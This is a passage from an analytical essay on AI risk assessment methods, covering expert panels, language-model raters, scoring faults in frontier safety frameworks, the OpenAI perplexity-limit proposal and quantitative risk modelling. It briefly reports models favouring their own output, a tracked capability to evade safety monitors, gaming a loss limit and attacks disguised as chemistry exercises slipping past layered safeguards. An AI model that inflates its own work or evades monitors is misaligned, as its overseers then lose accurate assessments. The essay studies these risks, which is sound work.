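Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration in other subjects report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many better understood when it applied and when their opponent's did. That could be more useful to a safety team than a compromise. If the team learns that Ruth's estimate holds when attackers lack laboratory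 experience and Tom's holds when they have it, the team knows what to investigate next.

### Language models as raters

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that expert panels are slow and expensive, and that few people know enough about both AI and the danger in question. It also describes attempts to use language models instead. In cybersecurity, the models' estimates have been internally coherent and have moved in plausible directions, which is encouraging, but they could still be systematically wrong.

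*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests panels of language models that give estimates, receive feedback and revise them, much as human experts do. The models' estimates moved in the same direction as those of human panels and were often close to them in size. The spread of the models' estimates showed which questions were most uncertain but not how uncertain they were, and the feedback stage narrowed it further. Differences in the first round and differences between underlying models indicated uncertainty better than the final spread.

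A panel made up of copies of one model has a more basic weakness, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* raters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two raters' errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent raters:

effective number of raters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty copies with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 20 ÷ 16.2, or about 1.2, independent assessors. Adding 80 more copies would barely change that number. The same formula applies to people, so 20 employees who have read the same internal reports may also be worth far fewer than 20 independent assessors.

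Models can also favor their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

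Epoch's tasks were not risk assessments, so the size of this bias could be quite different when a model rates a danger or a safeguard. Repeating the rating would not reveal the bias, because a model that always overrates its own work is consistent. Anthropic's 26% estimate of Claude's role in its research relied on ratings by its own models. The company could check for this bias by having people grade a sample of the same work without knowing whether Claude or a colleague had led it.

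## Which of these errors occur in AI safety frameworks?

People who assess AI models disagree for much the same reasons as hospital teams and drug makers, but only some of the scoring faults of FMEA and risk matrices apply to AI safety frameworks. A drug maker may have hundreds of possible failures to rank, while a safety framework covers perhaps half a dozen risks and is mainly used to judge whether a model has reached a certain level. Most developers therefore have no reason to multiply ratings, so they avoid the arithmetic faults of the risk priority number (RPN). They do use categories and cut-offs, which have their own faults.

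| Fault | Does it occur in AI frameworks? |
|---|---|
| The ranking depends on how ratings are labeled and multiplied | Rarely, though NVIDIA's framework is an exception |
| A larger risk ranks below a smaller one | Yes, if a threshold counts capability but not access |
| Very different risks get the same rating | Yes, especially in a tier with no upper limit |
| A cut-off is finer than the evidence | Yes, if a test score decides |
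| Safeguards get credit for their number | Yes, if staff only test them one at a time |

### A score of 49 out of 64

The framework mentioned earlier with hazard scores from 1 to 64 is NVIDIA's. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as likelihood × severity × observability, which is close to an RPN. Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two ratings, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how suddenly it begins. Observability is also the sum of two ratings, one for how hard the hazard is to detect and one for how hard it is to predict. Each of these four ratings can be 0.5, 1 or 2.

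The possible scores on NVIDIA's scale are as unevenly spaced as those of a risk priority number (RPN). The three highest are 64, 48 and 40, yet the sample analysis gives a disinformation hazard a 49, which the scale doesn't allow. Three safeguards then lower the score to 5. This drop of about 90% depends on how NVIDIA numbered its categories, so it doesn't mean that risk fell by 90%.

A larger problem is that severity doesn't include the number of people harmed. An instant, permanent fault in one warehouse robot would get the maximum severity of 4, while an engineered epidemic that spread gradually and killed millions would get 2.5. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of a score matters less than how it compares with others, but these scores rank the two harms in the wrong order. This probably does little damage in practice, because NVIDIA said it was not developing frontier models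 at the time.

Other developers avoid this error partly by leaving out the estimates they would have to multiply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) rated five developers on whether they stated their risk tolerance as a numerical severity multiplied by a numerical probability. xAI got half marks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which hadn't multiplied ratings, got no marks.

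At the 2025 conference that Ava O'Donnell reported on, Arie Menachem of Novo Nordisk recommended replacing numbered ratings with descriptive words and putting more effort into defining those words beforehand. AI developers largely follow the first recommendation.

### When the less capable model is the greater risk

Cox's reversals come from grids with two axes, so they don't occur with a capability threshold, which has only one. Ranking models by a capability threshold can still put their risks in the wrong order, even if it orders their capabilities correctly, because risk also depends on who can use the model.

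Suppose Model A raises an attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but the company offers it only to vetted laboratories, and one attacker gets access in ten years. Model B raises the chance by 4 points, but anyone can download it, and ten attackers use it in the same period. Model A adds 0.1 expected successes and Model B adds 0.4. If the threshold for the increase per attacker lies between 4 and 10 points, the company has to protect Model A but may release Model B without safeguards.

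Ziosi and colleagues find that many frameworks cover how a company deploys a model less systematically than what the model can do. Google considers the scale of a release when it judges the remaining risk, but only for models that have reached one of its levels. It treats a model below all of these levels as acceptable to deploy, so nobody would have to make the comparison that shows B is more dangerous.

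### One tier, three thousand times the risk

Range compression is common in AI frameworks because the worst harms have no natural upper limit. Suppose a developer uses a category for risks with a 1% to 5% yearly chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths. A risk with a 1.2% chance of causing 1,200 deaths would fall in the same category as one with a 4.5% chance of causing 1,000,000.

0.012 × 1,200 = 14.4 expected deaths a year

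0.045 × 1,000,000 = 45,000 expected deaths a year

The second figure is 3,125 times the first. The likelihoods differ by a factor of less than four, so the open-ended severity band causes nearly all the compression. If each severity band covered a tenfold range, these two risks would be at least two bands apart, even if the developer kept its rough likelihoods. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, is also open-ended.

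The same thing happens to models that pass a threshold. In the invented trial, 2% of novice teams could make a weapon with ordinary tools and 5% could do it with a model. A later model might raise the figure to 40%. With ten attempts in a decade, the earlier model would add 0.3 expected successes and the later one 3.8, but both "significantly help" novices. If both had safeguards that stopped nine attempts in ten, the later model would still add 0.38, making it more dangerous than the earlier model without safeguards.

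A higher tier would help only if it separated these two models. OpenAI's Critical level might not separate them, because it requires a new route to harm, whereas the later model makes an existing route much easier. The European Code requires developers to define at least one tier their model hasn't reached, which helps unless they set that tier so high that several generations of models fall below it.

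Compression does no harm if the safeguards for a tier are strong enough for the most dangerous model in it. A tier with no upper limit can always include a more dangerous model, so a company can't design safeguards for the worst case. It has to keep checking whether safeguards that were strong enough for the first model in the tier are still strong enough for the latest.

### Two models on either side of 60%

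Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores at least 60% on a proxy evaluation. One model scores 58% and another 62%, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 4 percentage points. A test of about 150 independent questions would have this precision.

The standard error of the gap between the models' scores is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, which is larger than the gap itself. If the models were equally capable, their scores would still differ by 4 points or more almost half the time. Without other evidence, there is about a 31% chance that the model scoring 58% belongs above the line, and the same chance that the model scoring 62% belongs below it. The chance that at least one of them is on the wrong side is slightly more than half.

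Kevin O'Donnell's question about how much RPNs of 58 and 62 differ has no good answer, because a point of RPN isn't a unit of anything. A test score, by contrast, counts correct answers, so the developer can work out how much of a gap between two scores is noise and reduce that noise by adding questions. With eight times as many questions, the standard error of the gap would fall to 2 points, and a 4-point difference would be fairly good evidence that one model was better at the test.

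Broader measures are also noisy. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If a rule set an upper limit of 155, the model would pass, but the interval would include scores on both sides of the limit.

The easiest remedy is to act at a lower score. A model whose true score is 60% has about a 5% chance of scoring below 53.4%, so a developer that acts at 53.4% will rarely miss a model whose true score is 60% or higher. The new cut-off is just as abrupt as the old one, but most mistakes will be unnecessary safeguards instead of missed dangers.

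This calculation covers only chance. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes to a prompt's wording or a test's setup can shift the results considerably, and a longer test repeats such an error in every question. Staff can also take advantage of the noise by retesting. If a model's true score is 62%, the chance that it scores below 60% is about 31% on one test, but about 67% on at least one of three tests with fresh questions. A company that allows retests should decide beforehand how to combine the scores.

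### Three safeguards with one weakness

Developers often put several safeguards between a user and a dangerous answer. Suppose a classifier screens each request, the model is trained to refuse dangerous ones, and another classifier checks the answer. Suppose also that each safeguard misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

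Now suppose that all three safeguards share a weakness that lets 5% of attacks through. The developer may have trained them on similar examples, so that none detects a request disguised as a chemistry exercise. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But about 5% of attacks, or 500 in 10,000, now get past all three, which is fifty times the calculated figure.

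A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help. The chance that all the safeguards fail together would stay at about 5%, whereas fixing half of the shared weakness would cut it to roughly 2.5%. An AI developer could measure each safeguard carefully and still underestimate this chance by assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Drug makers that rate a risk by counting their ways of detecting it make a cruder version of the same mistake.

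Simkin and colleagues write that safeguards at several points in a system ensure that the others still work if one "is compromised". This holds when the safeguards fail for different reasons, but not when a single exemption switches off several filters at once, as happened with Anthropic's contractor chats.

A developer can look for shared weaknesses by attacking the whole system instead of its parts. In this example, 60 attacks on the combined safeguards would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). To show that the joint failure rate was below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attacks without a success, which automated testing makes feasible. But the attacks have to resemble those that real attackers would try, and it is hard to know whether they do. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well frontier AI controls work as severely limited, partly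 because many of the controls are new.

Also, a real attacker who finds a disguise that works can keep using it and share it with others, so 5% may be too low for anyone who has read about it on a forum.

### A measure that leaves out half the training

Replacing an assessor's opinion with a metric removes one source of subjectivity, but it can still measure the wrong thing, as a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic illustrates.

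In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as a yardstick for shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each token that might come next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the token that did come next)

Lower log-perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Developers also call this quantity pretraining loss, because models learn to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training.

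*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this stage. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called on companies to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

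Perplexity has an obvious advantage over a survey of 16 employees, because two auditors with the same model and the same text should get the same value, whatever they think about AI. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data and calls loss, from which perplexity is calculated, an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

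Most importantly, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, along with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
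| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The table thus has both main faults of a risk matrix. Models of very different ability have almost the same loss, and a weaker model appears more advanced than a stronger one. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most, which is what a safety limit needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

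According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

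Even honest companies can get figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a one-in-eight chance. The log-perplexity per token is 2.08 if the word is one token, but 0.69 if it is three tokens with a 50% chance each, though the prediction is equally good. This is a scoring artifact in the strict sense, and dividing by the number of words instead of tokens would remove it.

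Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Choosing the limit still requires judgment. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, a model would cross the range in about seven weeks, which may leave little time to find out. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, so the error may not be negligible compared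 with a range only 0.02 wide.

Kaplan's objections rule out a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also asked for other measurements. According to Larsen and colleagues, he himself named the gap after pretraining as one of the challenges. They think even a simple perplexity limit would do more good than harm, because it would slow development and companies could improve the rule later. They also consider it harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, which seems right because an auditor can check for a missing letter Z more easily than for a missing argument.

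According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead track a capability score for the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger but are harder to measure. Gemini 3 Pro's interval on Epoch's public index is nearly 7 points wide, about the same as the gap between o1 and o3 on Anthropic's version, and estimating acceleration takes considerable judgment, as the doubling threshold showed.

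### When a coarse tier is worth its cost

A tier discards information, but staff can apply it more quickly than a detailed estimate, and outsiders can understand it without following the calculations. It also commits the company to a response before anyone knows which model will need it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safeguards may become more ad hoc. It adds that protection against biological or cyber risks can take a long time to prepare, so a company needs to know early what will trigger the work.

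Committing to a fixed rule matters most when the people deciding have a stake in the result. About three times in ten, a fixed cut-off of 60% would wrongly clear a model whose true score is 62%. A committee that can weigh all the evidence should do better, but if its members badly want to release the model, they may find a reason to clear it every time. Across many releases, that bias could easily do more damage than the fixed rule's random errors.

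The discarded information matters only if it would change what someone does. If a company would withhold any model with a 1% to 5% chance of causing more than 1,000 deaths, it doesn't need to know whether the expected toll is 14 or 45,000. It does need that estimate if it has only enough engineers to strengthen the safeguards on one of two models, or if it plans to release both with the same protection. Coarse tiers therefore work well for triggering a minimum response but poorly for deciding how much more to do. A company can keep the underlying estimates for that second decision by adding a few lines to the file.

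A tier can bind a company only if people can tell when a model has reached it. They can tell with a threshold like "at least 60% on this test", even though the test is noisy, but not with one like "significantly help", because staff can decide what it means after seeing the results. Many thresholds in AI frameworks are vague in this way, so developers lose the detail of a numerical estimate and get little of the commitment that would justify the loss.

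## Can estimated probabilities replace ratings and tiers?

Sorting risks into tiers loses detail that a developer could keep by estimating the risk directly, as Kevin O'Donnell and critics of risk matrices recommend. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces the practice to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. The method assumes that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system can fail. That is much harder for a general-purpose AI model, so researchers have had to adapt the method.

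### From a scenario to a number

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has developed one of the most detailed versions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a specific scenario and split it into parts that an expert can estimate:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

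Suppose Ruth and Tom do this for the attack on the city's water supply. They first leave out any help from AI.

| Part | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Attackers get into the utility's network | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| They then reach the control system | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| They then shut off the water | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The best guesses give 2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08 successful attacks a year, or about an 8% chance of one. Multiplying all the lowest figures gives 0.004, and multiplying all the highest gives 1.08, 270 times as much. But the four parts are unlikely to be at the same extreme together, and a Monte Carlo simulation takes this into account. It draws a value for each part from its range, favoring values near the best guess, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. With the PERT distribution, a standard curve for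 such estimates, about nine in ten results would fall between 0.04 and 0.2. The average would be about 0.11, higher than 0.08 mainly because the number of attempts could be far above the best guess but only a little below it.

Ruth and Tom then link the estimate to test results. They take five hacking tasks, ordered by difficulty. For each task, they ask what each part of the estimate would be if attackers had a model that could reliably solve that task and the easier ones. They might decide that a model able to solve the fourth task would raise the attempts from 2 to 3 a year and the chance of getting into the network from 25% to 35%. Their best guesses then give 3 × 0.35 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.168 successful attacks a year, about twice as many as before. If each attack costs $50 million, the model adds $4.4 million a year in expected harm.

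Multiplying the average pass rates for each stage of an attack can easily give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three stages 60% of the time, while the others pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 35%, and 0.35³ is about 4%. But nearly 11% of attacks would succeed ((0.6³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2), because the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly skilled and will probably pass the next. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by asking for the chance of passing each stage given success at the earlier ones. They leave out some other links, such as that more people will probably attempt an attack if it works more often. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. The number of possible links also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five parameters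 to 45 among ten.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show which events affect which others and update the estimates as evidence arrives. They can represent many of the missing links, but they need more numbers. Experts would have to supply 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities to describe fully how one yes-or-no event depends on ten others.

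*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a less demanding approach. Assessors trace paths from a model's capabilities to possible harms, and document their reasoning and uncertainty. According to Murray and colleagues, assessors estimate likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. They use bands that span orders of magnitude. Each band still groups different probabilities together, but readers can see how wide the range is, which they can't with a label like "very low".

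### Getting numbers from experts

Experts have to supply most of the figures in such a model. SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a form of Delphi survey. Experts first make private estimates, then discuss them as a group and revise them privately, and the organizers combine the results. To curb overconfidence, the organizers ask each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

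The experts use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguity, and they don't have to agree at the end. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which discussion made answers more accurate. But discussion doesn't always clear up ambiguity. In the paper's own pilot study, the researchers had to exclude two experts who had misunderstood the question.

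Another method, which Cooke published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organizers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts answer with ranges, and they score well if the ranges contain the true answer about as often as they say and are narrow enough to be useful. Suppose Ruth and Tom each give 90% ranges for 20 quantities. Ruth's ranges contain the true value the expected 18 times, and Tom's only 10 times. If Ruth then gets a weight of 0.8 and Tom 0.2, their probability estimates of 4% and 15% combine to 6.2%, compared with 9.5% for a simple average.

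Such weights may be useful for AI. SaferAI's study of cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, so some seemed much better than others at recognizing when they might be wrong. The study still gave all the experts equal weight. It had no true values to compare their answers with, and an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

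A trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, offered a rare chance to check experts' estimates. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

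| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five novices actually succeeded in one group and about four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a small benefit from the models, but a true success rate of 27% is very unlikely.

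The superforecasters were more accurate than the virologists, which suggests that a forecasting record may predict accuracy better than knowledge of the subject. But the groups were small, and the differences between them are uncertain. Weighting people by their past accuracy would probably have improved the combined forecast, but it would still have been too high because every group overestimated. Even the superforecasters predicted three times the actual success rate with language models.

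Forecasters' accuracy on test questions may also tell us little about their accuracy on the question that matters. Parry and colleagues asked the same people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best. We can't tell which is closer to the truth, because predicting how novices will do in a laboratory is quite different from predicting whether anyone will release a pathogen.

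### Three experts, two averages

Combining estimates can create scoring artifacts of its own. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

arithmetic mean = (0.1% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 3.7%

geometric mean = ∛(0.1% × 1% × 10%) = 1%

If the company's limit is 2%, the choice of average decides whether it can release the model.

Both averages are defensible. The arithmetic mean, 3.7%, is the chance of disaster if one of the three experts is right and we have no idea which. The geometric mean treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as errors of equal size, so the outer two estimates cancel out, leaving 1%. It is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a single very high estimate but more sensitive to a single very low one. If the most optimistic expert had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would drop to 0.1%, while the arithmetic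 mean would stay at about 3.7%. The median would be 1% either way.

A company should therefore choose its method before it sees the estimates, and publish the individual answers so that others can try a different method. SaferAI's simulation picks one expert at random for each run and uses all of that expert's answers, which has much the same effect as an arithmetic mean. In its ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean estimate of the total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A relatively small number of very high results raised the mean, so a median would have been lower.

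### What the cyberattack models found

In the SaferAI pilot, experts considered one stage of an attack, in which a criminal group creates malware and deploys it against a large company. The pilot used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. They thought the models of the time would raise this to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest challenges would raise it to 40–65%.

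The later study covered nine complete scenarios, from simple phishing to state espionage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts.

AI at the level of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered it in the other two, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The decrease was also partly an artifact, because the original estimates often had wide, lopsided ranges and the language model tended to replace them with narrow, symmetrical ones. Ruth could produce the same effect by changing her range for the number of attempts from 1–6 to 1.5–2.5. Her best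 guess would still be 2, but the average would fall from 2.5 to 2 and the estimated risk would fall by a fifth.

For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together made these differences larger, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

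SaferAI has some evidence that an expert can spot bad inputs, at least for cyberattacks. It asked one reviewer to check 12 probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. But this was only one person, and cybersecurity has far more data on past attacks than most other areas of AI risk.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change it. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

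The experts' higher forecast was conditional on AI reaching that level, which most of them expected to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that AI had already reached that level by April 2025.

Forecasters in the Active Site trial made the opposite mistake and expected too much of AI. Models seem to have passed the written test much sooner than experts expected, but to have helped novices in the laboratory less than expected. If so, the test score is a weaker sign of danger than the 1.5% forecast implies. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones may help more.

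Learning the trial's results lowered the median forecast of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, participants gave a median forecast of 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would therefore roughly double the initial risk estimate. These forecasts give a developer a rough way to turn a trial result into a probability of harm, which a capability threshold doesn't provide.

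### Setting a limit

Once a company can estimate a risk, it can compare the estimate with a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company is willing to accept. OpenAI defines severe harm but doesn't give a maximum probability for it.

A company can refuse to release any model whose estimated risk is above the limit, or use the limit to set its capability thresholds. Suppose Ruth and Tom's employer will accept no more than 0.12 successful attacks on the water supply a year. They estimate 0.11 for a model that can solve the third hacking task and 0.168 for one that can solve the fourth, so solving the fourth becomes the capability threshold. Staff then only have to run the test, and anyone who thinks the threshold is in the wrong place can check the calculation behind it.

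In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try this for real models, using expected harm per year as a common unit for comparing companies' thresholds. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Their reference point is $1 billion, the level of damage that counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53. To keep the added annual cost below that level, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

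These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The starting point, a worldwide cost of $500 billion a year without AI, could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose most of the other inputs themselves, and they count how AI helps attackers but not how it helps defenders. Also, the $1 billion in the law refers to a single incident, while their total adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

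Yet the estimated harm stays well above the reference point even if some assumptions are far off. It is still about $18 billion if we ignore all the added harm from the less skilled attackers, and about $3.7 billion if the worldwide cost is also only $100 billion. The estimate for access restricted to vetted users is less reliable. It is below $1 billion on the central assumptions but comes within a factor of two of that figure if the worldwide cost is near the top of its range.

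Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget, regardless of the dollar figure. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while earlier models never did. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success is always enough to trigger them.

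Anterola and colleagues conclude that no numerical limit is defensible yet for biological weapons. Almost no sophisticated modern attacks are on record, so nobody can observe how often they succeed or how many people they would kill. Splitting the scenario into stages is still useful because it shows what to measure. AI already helps a lot with planning, but even if planning always succeeded, a later laboratory stage that works only 1% of the time would limit overall success to at most 1% of attempts. Most current tests concentrate on planning and design, so they want estimates for the physical stages, where AI tools and automated laboratories are starting to lower the barriers.

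They don't estimate harm for automated AI research. They propose a threshold of AI progress at five times its usual pace for at least three months.

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose risk counts toward the limit. Suppose a government accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that AI will cause a disaster with more than 1,000 deaths. If ten developers each offer five models and the government divides the limit equally among the models, each model's limit is one in 500,000. If every developer instead applies the full limit to each of its models, the total risk could be nearly fifty times what the government intended.

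Regulators set such limits for aircraft and nuclear plants on behalf of the people who bear the risk. A developer that sets its own limit benefits from a loose one. According to Anterola and colleagues, no existing law or body can enforce a shared limit on AI companies, though they think the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 eventually could. SB 53 itself penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, but not for exceeding a shared limit.

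### The case against numbers

Critics object that without a record of past disasters, a probability is just an opinion expressed as a number. Anterola and colleagues largely agree when it comes to biological attacks. Experts can refine their estimates, but no one can check them against attacks that have never happened. Even for cyberattacks, the record is getting harder to use, because as more criminals adopt AI, it is harder to observe what they could do without it.

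Defenders of probabilities usually reply that verbal ratings depend on the same missing evidence. A company that rates a risk "very low" has also judged its probability, but in a form that nobody can test. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to disprove than a prediction of a "significant" rise. This is a good argument when harms are common, but it doesn't help much when they are rare. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, there is about a 90% chance of ten years without one. If it is 0.1%, the chance is about 99%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very little evidence of which estimate was right.

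Numbers can also seem more precise than they are. A manager who reads that a model adds $68 billion of harm may forget the assumptions behind the figure, and people often drop the range when they copy a figure into a summary. Even the range may be too narrow. SaferAI's ranges describe experts' uncertainty about the average harm, and Murray and colleagues warn that this probably underestimates the total uncertainty when a few extreme events cause much of the damage. They recommend modeling those events separately.

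A company can get a low estimate without telling an obvious lie. The water-supply estimate multiplies five inputs: the number of attempts, the probabilities for three stages, and the cost of each attack. Lowering each by 20% cuts the total by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), though each change might look reasonable alone. People can bias a verdict on "significantly help" just as easily, and outsiders can't see how it was done, whereas they can dispute each of the five inputs if the company publishes them. If it publishes only the total, the estimate may be worse than a verbal verdict because it looks more objective.

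Estimates also go out of date quickly, and there is no good solution to this yet. During SaferAI's pilot in early 2025, no available model could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were excluding Cybench because models could solve about 93% of it, so it could no longer distinguish dangerous models from more dangerous ones. Replacing the estimates is slow, since experts may need up to a month of part-time work for one scenario. Language models are much faster, but they gave lower estimates in the ransomware study, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

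A risk model also covers only the scenarios that someone chose to include. SaferAI's categories of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations, which its researchers narrowed to nine, most of which resemble past attacks. They accept that this could miss something new, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but think such cases are probably a small part of the risk over the next year. Drug makers could have made the same judgment about nitrosamines in sartans, a risk they had never heard of.

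### Where a rough number helps

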